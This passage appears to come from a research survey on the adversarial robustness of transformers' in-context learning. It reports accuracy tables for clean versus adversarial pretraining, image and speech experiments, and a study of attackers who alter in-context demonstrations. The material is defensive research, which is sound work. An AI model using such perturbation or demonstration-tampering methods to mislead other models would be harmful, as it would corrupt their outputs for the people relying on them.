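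Simulations with 100 features, ten layers and 1,000 pretraining tasks show both costs:

| Demonstrations | Clean pretraining: clean / robust accuracy | Adversarial pretraining: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

More demonstrations made the cleanly pretrained transformer more accurate but less robust, as one would expect if the demonstrations helped it find the fragile clean head. The standard deviation of its robust accuracy across runs was 16 points at 100 demonstrations and 13 points at 1,000. Because the attack is exact, these scores do not have the uncertainty of scores under PGD.

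Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention and tested them on telling apart pairs of image classes absent from pretraining, with 50 demonstrations per class. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The attacker perturbed PCA features of the images, not the pixels. These transformers are not linear in the query, so the tests used two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, which again give only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

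### What must stay the same for the new task

The new tasks in Kumano's theorem differ from the old ones only in orientation. If μ or Σ also changed, the combination of layers selected in pretraining could be wrong. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) also assumes that tasks are related, in that they all use the same few linear features. It proves that adversarial training can find those features more accurately when the source tasks vary widely in difficulty. The speech method makes no assumption about how the tasks' labels are related, because its first stage uses no labels. However, it needs the layers to remain stable on the new recordings, and it protects only heads that average the layers with nonnegative weights.

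Both methods also pretrain against a particular kind of attack. Clean demonstrations contain no information about ρ, so the transformer's parameters must already reflect it, and a different ρ would require a different head. Mousavi and colleagues varied the noise limit from 24 to 36 decibels, which caps the perturbation's Euclidean norm at between 6.3% and 1.6% of the recording's. The ranking of the methods stayed the same on the intent task, but every attack still added a small digital waveform with a limited Euclidean norm. Neither paper tests robustness to a type of perturbation absent from pretraining.

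The examples of the new task must be clean as well as numerous. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies attackers who alter the demonstrations instead of the query. Adversarial training improved robustness to these attacks too. Longer prompts could help when the attacker altered a fixed number of demonstrations, but not a fixed proportion.
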